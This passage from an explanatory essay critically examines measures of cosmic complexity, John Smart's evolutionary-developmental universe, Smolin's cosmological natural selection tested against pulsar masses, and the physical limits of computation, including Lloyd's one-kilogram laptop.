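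Human activities show the same circularity. Modis objected to Chaisson's ranking of cycling above playing the violin, and Solis found a similar problem with sewing. Chaisson's source lists hand sewing at more than 500 kilocalories an hour, about as much as chopping wood with an axe, while the tables Solis consulted list it at 65 to 125. Sewing needs fine control of small muscles but very little energy, so if complexity means skill, Φm understates the complexity of sewing.

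Modis made the same complaint about machines, saying that nobody will accept that a jet engine is a thousand times as complex as a mammal. Chaisson more or less accepts a smaller version of that claim. He writes that jets may be "a hundred times more complex than a thinking mammalian being", and that critics refuse to believe it because they want humans to be special. That may be true of some critics, but it doesn't explain why it also seems wrong to rank a hair dryer above a laptop, since that comparison doesn't involve humans.

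He has three other replies. His defence of outliers, that evolution needs variation, works well for a sprinting cheetah or a briefly flaring galaxy but less well for microbes. They had the Earth to themselves for well over a billion years and still greatly outnumber everything else, so if they don't fit, the theory fails in the typical case.

He also says that the general upward trend matters more than the exact values. Solis is sympathetic, and suspects that Φm will roughly follow the main steps of Big History once someone has measured enough examples. The phytoplankton result makes that pattern less likely among living things. The trend from stars to animals to machines would still hold, but rough measurements of a few broad categories would be enough to show it.

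Chaisson distinguishes complexity from intelligence, so he can consistently rate a chip as more complex than a brain without claiming that it is more intelligent.

### Functional information

Two newer measures try to do without energy. Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, propose that complexity rises wherever many arrangements of the same parts compete and the ones that work best survive. They measure it by functional information:

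I = −log₂ F

F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that do a particular job at least as well as the system being measured. A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 possible codes. If one code opens it, F is 1/10,000 and the functional information is 13.3 bits. If the lock is worn and ten codes open it, the functional information drops to 10 bits because working codes are less rare.

Researchers can estimate F for small molecules by making huge numbers of random ones and testing them. In 2004, James Carothers and colleagues did this with short strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, that bind to a target molecule. Binding ten times more tightly took about ten more bits, which means that suitable strands were about a thousand times rarer. In 2024, Hazen and Wong applied the idea to minerals and argued that mineral evolution has a limit because chemistry allows only so many stable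 kinds.

Functional information handles the AI cases much better than Φm does. A network with random weights can't write programs, so it scores almost nothing for that job, while a trained model scores very high because so few settings of its weights would work. The more efficient chip scores the same as the other one if the job is just to do the calculation, and higher if the job includes using no more than 50 watts.

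But nobody can calculate F for anything so large. A language model may have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, and researchers can't test a fair sample of the possible settings when useful ones are so rare. F also depends on the function being scored, so a model has one value for translating French and another for playing chess. A star has no obvious function. Wong, Hazen and colleagues count simply lasting as a function, which lets them include stars and minerals but makes it hard to compare these with a brain.

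### Assembly theory

The chemist Lee Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker developed assembly theory with others. Its assembly index is the smallest number of joins needed to make an object from basic parts, when anything already made can be reused. The word BANANA has an index of 4: N and A make NA, two NAs make NANA, B and A make BA, and BA and NANA make BANANA. Adding one letter at a time would take five joins.

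The theory also counts copies. A complicated molecule could appear once by luck, but millions of identical ones suggest that some process keeps making them. Abhishek Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, combine the two:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) (nᵢ − 1) / N

Here aᵢ is the assembly index of object i, nᵢ is its number of copies and N is the total number of objects. An object that exists only once adds nothing. In earlier laboratory tests, Cronin's group found indices above about 15 only in samples from living things or their products, so the index might help detect life on other planets.

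Critics dispute both the threshold and the theory's novelty. Hazen, Wong and others calculated in 2024 that some molecular structures in minerals, which can form without life, are as complex by this index as large biological molecules. Hector Zenil and colleagues argue that the index is essentially a form of data compression, and that existing compression methods sort the same molecules at least as well. Supporters reply that the index differs mathematically from standard compression and describes how objects could physically form. The theory is most convincing for molecules, whose index chemists can estimate in a laboratory.

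The theory would be much less useful for AI. A model's file is long and has little repetition, so its index would be very high, and a company may keep thousands of copies. But a file of random numbers of the same length would also have a very high index, and someone could copy it just as often. We could use the theory to conclude, correctly, that something had copied both files, but not to tell which one could do anything.

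| Case | Φm | Functional information | Assembly theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chips, same calculation, one on half the power | Thriftier chip scores half | Equal, or thriftier chip higher if saving power is part of the job | Depends on their structure |
| Trained model and random network | Equal | Trained model far higher | Similar, for equal numbers of copies |
| Computer on and off | Zero when off | Unchanged | Unchanged |
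| Soil bacterium and average plant | Bacterium up to 10,000 times higher | Too large to calculate | Too large to calculate |

Neither of the newer measures seems to have a published value for a large AI model. The nearest case for functional information is a 2007 study by Hazen and colleagues that included Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Walker argued in the essay *AI Is Life* (2023) that AI belongs to the same long evolutionary history as biology, but did not calculate a value for it.

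### What a fair test would need

A fair test of Φm would start with a ranking of complexity that doesn't use energy. Biologists and engineers could rank a few hundred systems by the number of different kinds of parts and the connections between them, without seeing any energy figures. If their rankings didn't at least roughly agree, there would be no standard to test Φm against.

The researchers would also have to decide what counts as part of each system before calculating anything. They could weigh everything the system needs to keep working when it gets only fuel, raw materials and information from outside. They could then average its energy use over a normal day or year. This rule would count a GPU together with its cooling and a brain together with its body. A different rule might be just as good, as long as the researchers applied it equally to trees, cars and cities and didn't change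 it after seeing the results.

The sample would have to include bacteria, parasites, hair dryers and efficient chips, chosen at random from complete lists. It would show how common exceptions are, and therefore whether *Azotobacter* is an outlier.

Comparisons within each category would be the most informative, because stars, animals and machines differ in so many ways that almost any measure might put them in the expected order. If Φm tracks complexity, it should be higher for the more complex of two bacteria, two computers or two AI systems more often than chance. On the figures available so far, it does poorly with computers, and it can't distinguish a trained AI model from an untrained one on the same hardware.

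## From convergent evolution to a developing universe

Smart argues from biology rather than by measuring complexity, so the problems with energy rate density don't affect his argument. His chapter in NASA's *Cosmos and Culture* uses identical twins as an example. The twins start with the same genes but differ in their fingerprints, the fine structure of their organs and the connections between their neurons. On a larger scale they look alike, and they mature and age at similar rates. Smart calls the unpredictable detail evolutionary and the predictable stages developmental, and he expects to find both in every complex system.

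Biologists use "evolution" and "development" differently from Smart. For them, evolution is change in the inherited traits of a population over generations. The differences between twins' fingerprints don't qualify, because they arise within one lifetime and neither twin passes them on. According to the University of Melbourne's *You Can't Bake the Same Cake Twice*, researchers call the unexplained differences between identical twins "developmental variation", the reverse of Smart's label. Fields and Levin, in *Does Evolution Have a Target Morphology?*, suggest that evolution and development differ mainly in scale, and don't treat them as opposites. Smart can redefine the words, but evidence about evolution in the biologists' sense may then have little bearing on evolution in his.

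Smart's definitions are also easy to satisfy. If you roll a die 600 times, you can't predict any single roll, but you can expect about 100 sixes. By his test, the individual rolls are evolutionary and the approximate number of sixes is developmental, so the die rolls contain both kinds of change, as the universe certainly does. He lists classical mechanics among the apparently developmental processes, so a falling stone would count as developmental too.

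### The 95/5 rule

In the NASA chapter, Smart tentatively proposes a rule of thumb that, on average, 95 percent of the information and computation needed to describe how a complex system forms and runs is evolutionary and works from the bottom up, while 5 percent is developmental and works from the top down. He gives a few rough examples. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, perhaps 2 to 3 percent of 13,000 genes (about 260 to 390) belong to the toolkit that controls development. In a growing animal organ, perhaps 95 percent or more of the cells end up in places nobody could have specified in advance. Smart writes that the reasons for the rule are unclear to him, and that scientists may simply find evolutionary processes easier to see and describe.

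He didn't derive the figure from a theory, and nobody seems to have measured it across a fair sample of systems. It's also unclear what to measure, because the rule is about information and control, while one of his examples is a share of genes and the other a share of cells. A few hundred genes can switch thousands of others on and off, so 3 percent of the genes may have far more than 3 percent of the control.

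Some animals don't fit either. The adult hermaphrodite of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 959 body cells, and biologists have traced them through almost exactly the same series of divisions in every individual. If you count cells, as Smart does for organs, this worm is close to 100 percent developmental.

Evo-Devo Universe, the research community around Smart's ideas, now links the rule to the theory of facilitated variation. Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart, who developed the theory, argue that a small set of core processes in cells has barely changed for hundreds of millions of years, while the DNA that controls when and where cells use them has varied a great deal. The theory is a serious one, but it doesn't include the rule's number 5.

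The share of human DNA that natural selection has preserved doesn't give a reliable number for the rule. A comparison with the mouse in 2002 put that share at about 5 percent, but in 2023 the Zoonomia project compared 240 mammal species and found it was at least 10.7 percent. Much of that DNA also has little specifically to do with development, because cells need it for everyday chemistry. The rule may be a useful reminder that a few constraints can shape a whole system, but there is no good reason to believe its particular figures.

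### Would life turn out the same way twice?

These ideas bear on AI only if some of life's outcomes are predictable and intelligence is one of them. To support this, Smart relies on the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, whose book *Life's Solution* (2003) catalogues convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs all have streamlined bodies because that shape reduces drag in water. Conway Morris concludes that evolution can find only a limited number of good solutions, and that something like human intelligence is one of them.

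Stephen Jay Gould had argued the opposite in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of animal fossils about 508 million years old, and letting it run again. He thought small accidents would decide which groups survived, and nothing like a human would appear. Conway Morris had helped to describe these fossils, and Gould built much of the book on that work.

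A list of convergences can't settle the argument, because it leaves out the traits that evolved once or not at all. In 2006 the biologist Geerat Vermeij compared 55 innovations that had evolved repeatedly with 23 that apparently evolved only once. The unique ones were significantly older. Early evolution may have been less repeatable, or other lineages may have evolved the same innovations and died out without leaving a trace. Smart sometimes counts unique events as convergences. He expects the 35 or so basic animal body plans to appear again on another Earth-like planet, but as far as anyone knows, each evolved only once on this one.

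Experiments can test claims about convergence better. The longest began in February 1988, when Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Each lives in its own flask with a little glucose. Every day, his team moves 1 percent of each population into fresh liquid, which allows between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample that they can later revive. Smart mentions the experiment as a way to test such claims but doesn't discuss its results.

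The 12 populations evolved in parallel in many respects. All of them evolved larger cells, and after 50,000 generations they outgrew their ancestor by roughly 70 percent. The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. One population began to eat it after about 31,500 generations, but the other 11 still haven't, even after tens of thousands of generations.

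Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski used the frozen samples to replay that population's history. They found no citrate-eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples did evolve the ability again, though rarely. Some earlier mutation, in place by generation 20,000, had made the change more likely, which is the kind of dependence on history that Gould had in mind.

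However, the result also depended on the conditions. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food and obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, with the first key mutations appearing in as few as 12 generations. A trait that seems like a rare accident in one environment can evolve routinely in another, so it is hard to say how likely a trait is without specifying the environment.

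How repeatable evolution appears also depends on the level of detail. Olivier Tenaillon and colleagues kept 115 populations of *E. coli* at 42.2 °C for 2,000 generations and sequenced one genome from each. Two populations typically shared about 3 percent of their exact mutations but about 20 percent of their mutated genes. This fits Smart's picture of unpredictable detail within a more predictable outline, but it doesn't support a fixed ratio between the two, because the shared percentage changes with the level of description.

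### Lizards, islands and the case of intelligence

Anole lizards are the best-known natural example of evolution repeating itself. On the four large islands of the Caribbean, biologists recognise six main types, each with a body suited to one part of the vegetation. Those that live on twigs have short legs, for instance, and those that live near the base of trunks have long ones. Jonathan Losos and colleagues used the lizards' DNA to show in 1998 that most types had evolved separately on each island rather than spreading from one to the next. The match between islands is incomplete, since Cuba and Hispaniola have all six types, Puerto Rico has five and Jamaica four, and some species have no counterpart elsewhere.

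Jason Kolbe, Losos and colleagues later ran an experiment. After a hurricane had wiped out the lizards on seven tiny islands in the Bahamas, they put a randomly chosen pair on each one in 2005. The pairs came from a larger island with trees, where long legs are useful, but the tiny islands had only scrub with thin branches. Over the next four years, the lizards' hind legs became shorter on all seven islands, as expected from the vegetation. Yet the islands whose founders had the longest legs still had the longest-legged lizards at the end, so the chance choice of founders still mattered.

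Conway Morris and Gould were therefore each partly right. But this evidence comes from closely related animals or bacteria, which start with nearly the same genes and face nearly the same problems. It is much weaker evidence of what would evolve from a different starting point on another planet.

Human-level intelligence is an especially hard case. Apes, crows and octopuses evolved problem-solving largely independently, which suggests that intelligence in a broad sense is useful enough to evolve repeatedly. But only one lineage has built technology that improves over hundreds of generations. Australia was isolated for more than 30 million years before people arrived, and in that time marsupials evolved counterparts of moles and wolves, but no species that built such technology.

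We can infer almost nothing about how likely this kind of intelligence was from the fact that it evolved once. Only a species that has it can ask the question, so everyone who asks will find that their own planet produced at least one such species, whether that happens on one living planet in two or one in a trillion. Smart may be right that intelligence is a normal outcome, but the convergent evolution of eyes and fins doesn't establish that. We also have no second example of his further step, from biological intelligence to AI.

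### Why embryos are predictable

Embryos reliably form hearts because those that failed to do so died and left no descendants. Over millions of generations, this selection produced genes that build a heart despite small disturbances. If the universe develops in the same sense, it must also have had ancestors and inherited traits from them that affected how many offspring they had.

Without that history, predictable stages are not evidence of development. Stars also go through predictable stages, which can be explained without supposing that natural selection shaped their ancestors. The philosopher John Wilkins made a similar objection in *Development of the universe* (2008), a blog post about the first conference of Smart's community. He called it a category error to say that the universe evolves in the biological sense, and compared this to the alchemists' belief that the heavens and the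 Earth mirror each other.

Wilkins goes too far in calling this a category error, because evidence couldn't fix a category error, but the biological sense would apply well enough if universes reproduced with inherited differences. Smart accepts that his analogy needs such a process. He takes it from the physicist Lee Smolin, who worked it out in the 1990s for reasons unrelated to embryology.

### Cosmological natural selection

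Smolin started from a puzzle about the constants of nature, such as the masses of particles and the strengths of forces. Physicists have to measure these numbers because no theory explains them, and many small changes to them would leave a universe without stars or chemistry. According to Smart, the standard model of particle physics has 19 such numbers, and astrophysics has about 15 more.

The physicist John Wheeler had already suggested that matter collapsing into a black hole might "bounce" and expand as the Big Bang of a new universe, closed off from the old one. Wheeler expected the physical constants to be random each time. Smolin instead supposed that each new universe has nearly the same constants as its parent, with small random differences. A universe whose constants lead to more black holes then has more offspring, which tend to make many black holes too. If one kind of universe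 makes 10 black holes and another makes 30, the second kind will have about 59,000 times as many descendants after ten generations. After enough generations, nearly all universes should have constants that favor black holes, and ours is probably one of them.

In 2013 the biologist Andy Gardner and the physicist Joseph Conlon restated this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe selection in any population:

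Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)] / w̄

Here z is the value of some constant in a universe, w is the number of offspring that universe has, and Δz is the average difference between the offspring's value and the parent's. A bar means an average over all universes. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of imperfect inheritance.

If one universe has z = 1 and 10 offspring and another has z = 2 and 30 offspring, the parents' average z is 1.5. If the offspring copy their parents exactly, the second term is zero and the first term is 0.25, which raises the average to 1.75. If the offspring's constants are instead random, as Wheeler supposed, and z averages 1.5, the second term is −0.25 and cancels the gain. Smolin's theory therefore depends on offspring inheriting their parents' constants, and physicists don't know whether they do.

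Life has no role in Smolin's version of this process, and people are a by-product of the physical constants that produce many black holes. Carbon and oxygen help cool gas clouds, which makes it easier for massive stars to form, so a universe with many black holes also happens to contain the ingredients of living things.

### A limit on neutron stars

Nobody can observe other universes, but Smolin's theory implies that most small changes to our universe's constants should lead to fewer black holes, because the constants should already be close to the best available for making them. Smolin checked this by estimating the effects of changing particular constants. According to Smart, he had covered 8 of about 20 by the mid-1990s.

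The best-known test concerns neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of some exploded stars. Above a certain mass, a neutron star collapses into a black hole, so a lower limit means more black holes. The limit may depend on the mass of the strange quark, one of the basic particles of matter. If strange quarks are light enough, particles called kaons, which contain them, should gather in the star's core. This would lower the pressure there, so the star would collapse at a lower mass. A universe tuned to make black holes should have strange quarks that light. Gerald Brown and Hans Bethe calculated in 1994 that the limit was near 1.5 solar masses, and Smolin used their result to predict that astronomers would find no neutron star above about 1.6. He later raised the figure to about 2, after nuclear physicists revised their models of the core.

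Astronomers have since weighed several heavy pulsars, neutron stars that send out regular radio pulses.

| Pulsar | Mass (Suns) | How astronomers weighed it |
|---|---|---|
| J1614−2230 | 1.97 ± 0.04 in 2010, later about 1.91 ± 0.02 | Delay of its pulses as they pass its companion |
| J0348+0432 | 2.01 ± 0.04 in 2013, later 1.81 ± 0.04 | Light of its companion, then pulse timing |
| J0740+6620 | 2.14 ± 0.10 in 2019, then 2.08 ± 0.07 in 2021 | Delay of its pulses as they pass its companion |
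| J1810+1744 | 2.13 ± 0.04 in 2021 | Light of a companion that it heats |
| J0952−0607 | 2.35 ± 0.17 in 2022 | Light of a companion that it heats |

The original limit of 1.6 is clearly wrong, since J0740+6620 lies nearly seven standard errors above it. The limit of 2 is doubtful but may hold. J0740+6620 is only about one standard error above 2, and J0952−0607 about two. J1810+1744 is about three above, but its mass depends on a model of how the pulsar heats one side of its companion, and the ±0.04 doesn't include any error from a fault in that model. Even a careful measurement can change by several times its stated error, as happened with J0348+0432.

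Smolin deserves credit for making a prediction that could fail, which neither Chaisson nor Christian does. Raising the limit was reasonable because the new figure came from better nuclear physics. But the revision shows how indirect the test is. If astronomers confirm a pulsar of 2.3 solar masses, a supporter could still blame the nuclear models, or say that the strange quark's mass can't change without altering something else that black hole formation depends on.

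Smart's own version would be harder to refute. He expects a universe to make many black holes but never the maximum, because living things always divide their resources between reproducing and maintaining their bodies. The biology is sound, but with this change a heavy neutron star would no longer count against the theory. Without a rule for how far below the maximum a universe should fall, almost any number of black holes would fit.

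### Objections from physics

Other critics doubt that our constants are near a maximum. Tony Rothman and George Ellis argued in 1993 that some changes to them would plausibly produce more black holes. One obvious change would be a lumpier early universe, in which dense regions collapse straight into black holes without forming stars first. Smolin replied that in the simplest models of inflation, the brief and very rapid expansion that may have followed the Big Bang, the number that controls the lumps also controls the size of the universe. A lumpier universe would therefore be much smaller and have fewer black holes overall. This reply works only if inflation was that simple, and observations have since ruled out some of the simplest models.

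In 2006 Alexander Vilenkin objected that even empty space should very occasionally produce a black hole through random quantum fluctuations, and that this would happen more often if the cosmological constant, which makes the universe's expansion speed up, were larger. Given unlimited time, these black holes would vastly outnumber those made by stars, so our small cosmological constant can't be the value that produces the most black holes. Smolin answered that Vilenkin was applying known physics to times and scales where there is no reason to trust it. That is fair, but the same criticism applies to Smolin's theory, since nobody has tested what happens inside a black hole.

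Leonard Susskind argued that a new universe can't inherit anything from its parent through a black hole, because the information that falls in eventually comes back out in the black hole's faint radiation. Most physicists now think the information does come out, but Smolin doesn't accept that this is settled. In some calculations in loop quantum gravity, an unfinished theory of gravity that he helped to create, a bounce replaces the infinite density inside a black hole. A bounce would give universes offspring, but it wouldn't show that they resemble their parents. The cosmologist Stephon Alexander told Smithsonian magazine, for *Earth’s Organisms Developed Via Evolution*, that only a theory of quantum gravity could explain how physical laws pass to a new universe. Physicists haven't yet agreed on such a theory.

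Darwin didn't know how inheritance worked either, and he was right about natural selection. But he could see that offspring resemble their parents, whereas nobody has observed a parent universe and its offspring to compare them.

### The Webb telescope and other recent work

The writer Julian Gough, best known for the story at the end of the video game *Minecraft*, has brought new attention to the idea. In *The key implication of Cosmological Natural Selection*, he reasons that the first universes must have been too simple to make stars. They would have reproduced through large clouds of gas that collapsed directly into giant black holes. Stars came later and let universes produce many more offspring, because the matter in one giant black hole can make millions of small ones. Gough concludes that in our universe, too, the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies formed first, by direct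 collapse, and helped to build the galaxies around them.

He published this on 8 July 2022, four days before the James Webb Space Telescope released its first data. Astronomers using Webb then found galaxies forming earlier than most models had implied. One of them, seen as it was 470 million years after the Big Bang, has a black hole nearly as massive as all its stars combined. Smithsonian magazine quotes the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jäger, who says that Gough predicted such findings and that somebody should test his ideas in a peer-reviewed form.

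Publishing the predictions beforehand was right, and the prediction of early giant black holes succeeded. But these black holes are weak evidence for evolving universes, because direct collapse doesn't require universes to evolve. Astronomers had proposed direct collapse decades earlier using ordinary physics, and in 2017 Priyamvada Natarajan and colleagues predicted that Webb would find galaxies whose black holes were unusually heavy relative to their stars.

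The step from evolution to Gough's prediction is also shaky. He assumes that what evolved first should form first, much as a human embryo develops gill-like folds inherited from its fish ancestors. But embryos often break this rule: teeth evolved before tongues, for instance, yet a mammal embryo forms its tongue first. Gough allows that evolution could have made the original mechanism depend on later structures. If giant black holes had turned out to form from stars, he could have explained it this way, so his prediction was less risky than it looked.

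A 2025 study by the computer scientist Lior Shamir suggests that our universe may lie inside a spinning black hole and have inherited its rotation. Of 263 spiral galaxies in Webb images, 158 appeared to rotate clockwise and 105 anticlockwise. If each direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen about once in a thousand samples. Shamir adds that the Milky Way's own rotation might explain the result instead. Even if the universe did inherit its spin, that wouldn't show that it also inherited its constants of nature, and only the constants matter to Smolin's theory.

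Smolin has also explored whether a universe could arrive at its laws without reproducing. In *The Autodidactic Universe* (2021), Alexander, Smolin and colleagues write some candidate laws of physics in a mathematical form that also describes certain learning machines, including neural networks. Evo-Devo Universe summarises the idea as a universe that might find its laws through something like a training run. But the same equations often describe unrelated things, such as a swinging pendulum and an electrical circuit, so the shared mathematics does not by itself show that the universe learns.

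### Universes that reproduce through intelligence

Several writers have proposed that universes reproduce through intelligent life, as Smolin proposed they do through stars. In 1994 the mathematician Louis Crane proposed that advanced civilizations would make small black holes, for instance as a source of power. Universes that produce such civilizations would have more offspring, so natural selection would favour constants that suit life. In 1995 the cosmologist Edward Harrison suggested that intelligent beings would create universes on purpose, choosing constants like their own so that life could arise again.

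James Gardner, a complexity theorist, developed this into the "selfish biocosm" in his book *Biocosm* (2003), the idea that the universe copies itself through life and intelligence. The philosopher Clément Vidal calls his version cosmological artificial selection, because the beings would use simulations to choose the constants, much as a breeder chooses which animals to mate. Smart thinks they would have much less control, because no intelligence can fully understand the system that produced it, and large changes to an organism's development usually kill it. He therefore expects the last minds in a universe to make only slight improvements to its successor. He thinks they would do this from black holes, the best place for advanced computing in his view.

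For selection to favour intelligence, civilizations would have to add noticeably to the number of black holes that stars already make. Gough cites a recent estimate of 40 quintillion (4 × 10¹⁹) stellar black holes in the observable universe so far. If there are about a trillion galaxies with one civilization in each, every civilization would have to make 40 million black holes to match the stars. Finding the material wouldn't be a problem, because at a million tonnes each, a mass in the range Crane has considered for generating power, 40 million black holes would weigh about four times as much as Phobos, the larger moon of Mars. But nobody knows how to make even one, or whether such a tiny black hole would produce a universe.

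A version that includes intelligence also needs to predict something that Smolin's doesn't. The fact that our constants allow intelligent life doesn't support it, because any observer would find such constants, even if they were random or selection had favoured only stars.

The best attempt so far is *Does Cosmological Evolution Select for Technology?* by Jeff Shainline, a physicist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Shainline (2020) argues that beings would need technology to make black holes, so selection should have favoured constants that suit stars, life and technology at once. The best constants for one of these may not be best for the others, and Shainline proposes calculations to see whether the actual values fall in the narrow ranges where all three are possible.

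This differs from Smolin's prediction. Suppose a small change to some constant would produce more stellar black holes but ruin the materials used in computer chips. Smolin would have to count that against his theory, whereas Shainline would expect it. Shainline's prediction also partly avoids the problem of observers, because people could exist and study the sky in a universe where lasers and microchips didn't work. It would be surprising if our constants turned out to be much better for such devices than life requires.

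But engineers invent devices to suit the materials they have. If silicon had behaved differently, they would have tried something else, and physicists in another universe might be struck by how well their constants suited a technology that is impossible here. A fair test would have to cover every technology that could make a black hole under each set of constants, and nobody can list those even for our own universe. Until someone can, a compromise between stars, life and technology could explain almost any constant that fails Smolin's test.

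## The trend toward smaller, denser computing and its physical limits

Smart's claim that advanced minds end up in something like a black hole doesn't depend on universes reproducing. It starts from a measurable trend, as computers have been getting smaller, faster and more efficient for about eighty years. He calls the broader trend STEM compression, meaning that leading complex systems use ever less space, time, energy and matter for each unit of computation or adaptation.

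Smart first set out the argument in June 2002, in the article "Answering the Fermi Paradox" for the Journal of Evolution and Technology. At the time he wrote MEST instead of STEM. The science fiction writer Damien Broderick (2002) warned on a mailing list that MEST was an old Scientology buzzword and suggested the other order, which Smart later used. In Centauri Dreams, Smart recalls that he first presented the hypothesis at an academic meeting in 2010. *Articles and Books*, a list from Smart's own organisation, the Acceleration Studies Foundation, describes the 2011 draft of his main paper as an update of the 2002 article.

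### The links in the argument

The argument is a chain, and the evidence for its links is very uneven.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| New complexity appears in ever smaller regions | Observed, along the path that led to humans |
| Computers get denser and use less energy per operation | Observed since the 1940s |
| This continues until physics stops it | Extrapolated |
| Minds move into the computers or arise there | Conjectured, with AI as partial evidence |
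| Civilizations turn inward instead of spreading | Conjectured |
| They end in a black-hole-like object | Conjectured |
| Every advanced civilization does this | Conjectured |

In his NASA chapter, Smart calls the first trend increasing locality. Matter once filled the universe almost evenly, but stars formed in galaxies, life appeared on at least one planet, and people built computers in that planet's cities. This trend describes where complexity begins, but it gives little reason to think that complexity stays there, because new things often start in a small region and then spread. Life now covers the Earth, people spread beyond Africa, and cables connect the cities.

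*The transcension hypothesis* supports the last link in its argument by comparing the universe to an embryo. It argues that civilizations that stay in ordinary space would be "developmental failures", and should be rare because such failures are rare late in an organism's development. This reasoning holds only if the universe develops as an embryo does, and there is no good evidence that it does.

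### Commanding energy or controlling small things

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilizations by how much power they use. A Type I civilization uses as much power as its planet receives in sunlight, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts for the Earth. Type II uses the whole output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun, and Type III uses the output of a galaxy. *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations* (Dvali and Osmanov, 2023) puts humanity at about 0.7 on this scale.

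The cosmologist John Barrow reversed this approach in his 1998 book *Impossibility* and ranked civilizations by the smallest things they can control. Centauri Dreams lists his levels: objects of our own size (I), genes (II), molecules (III), atoms (IV), atomic nuclei (V), elementary particles (VI) and space-time itself (Omega). People haven't reached these levels in order. Engineers ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942, biologists began splicing genes in 1973, and physicists first arranged single atoms into a pattern in 1989.

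Smart's hypothesis predicts progress on Barrow's scale without much progress on Kardashev's. One argument for this is that the range of scales below us is larger than the range above. The Planck length, the smallest distance at which present physics makes sense, is about 35 factors of ten smaller than a metre, while the observable universe is 27 factors of ten larger. But physicists have found no structure in the smallest 16 or so of those 35, so there may be nothing to build with at those scales.

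Controlling small things can also take large machines. The largest particle accelerator, at CERN, is a ring 27 kilometres around. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) uses accelerators as an example of how much energy such control needs, and suggests that civilizations may increase their energy use and their control of small things together. In *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Vidal argues that the outcome depends on energy supply. Scarce energy forces a civilization to be efficient, while plentiful energy lets it grow on Kardashev's scale as well. I find this more convincing than a universal turn inward, because it explains why civilizations might behave differently.

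### What physics allows

Erasing information costs energy, as Rolf Landauer showed in 1961. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after erasure it has one. By the formula S = k ln W, its entropy falls by k ln 2, so the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least that much. At absolute temperature T, the computer must therefore release heat of at least

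E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. This bound applies to erasing, not to computing in general. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which lose no information and so have no minimum heat. In practice, computers make errors, and removing them means erasing bits.

Speed depends on how much energy the computer contains. To do an operation, a bit has to change from one state to a clearly different one, and quantum mechanics makes this change slower when less energy is available. A system with average energy E can do at most

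2E / πħ

operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. One joule allows about 6 × 10³³ operations per second. The computer has to hold this energy but doesn't have to use it up.

Memory depends on both energy and size. According to the Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, this is about 10⁴² bits. Halving the radius halves the limit, and a black hole reaches it exactly.

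### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the limits on the speed and memory of a one-kilogram, one-litre laptop. If all its mass counts as usable energy, E = mc² gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows up to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd estimated its memory at about 2 × 10³¹ bits by assuming that the matter had turned into radiation filling the litre. This is far below the Bekenstein bound.

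The laptop would be at about 600 million degrees, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Heat from errors is another obstacle. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

Squeezing the laptop to a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres would turn it into a black hole. Its energy would stay the same, so its maximum speed would not change. But its memory would fall to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, which would fit on 160 hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

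Compressing the computer speeds up communication between its parts. A signal takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross the litre version, and each bit can flip billions of times in that interval. In the black hole, a signal gets around in less time than a bit takes to flip. The litre version therefore suits work that splits into independent parts, while the black hole suits work in which every step needs the result of the one before.

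| One kilogram as | Operations per second | Memory (bits) | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ | Indefinite |
| The one-litre "ultimate laptop" | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ | As long as something can contain it |
| A black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁹ seconds |

Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram black hole would compute no faster than a kilogram of matter filling one litre and would have far less memory, although Vidal, in *Black Holes* (2011), takes him to be arguing that the ultimate computer is a black hole. By Lloyd's formula, spreading the kilogram through 10,000 litres would increase its memory tenfold at the same speed, so compression helps with some tasks and hurts with others.

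The black hole's short lifetime is a bigger problem. It can do only about 10³² operations before it evaporates. A kilogram of ordinary matter at Lloyd's limit would do as many in ten nanoseconds and would still exist afterwards.

These are upper limits, and the real ones may be lower. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* estimates that a one-kilogram black hole could perform about 10⁴⁷ operations per second, several thousand times fewer than Lloyd's figure. Lloyd also calculated that Moore's law would need 250 years to reach his limits, and thought it highly unlikely to last that long. *Black Holes* cites a later estimate that puts the date at 2205. Both estimates only extrapolate a trend, without explaining how anyone would build the machine.

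### Getting an answer out of a black hole

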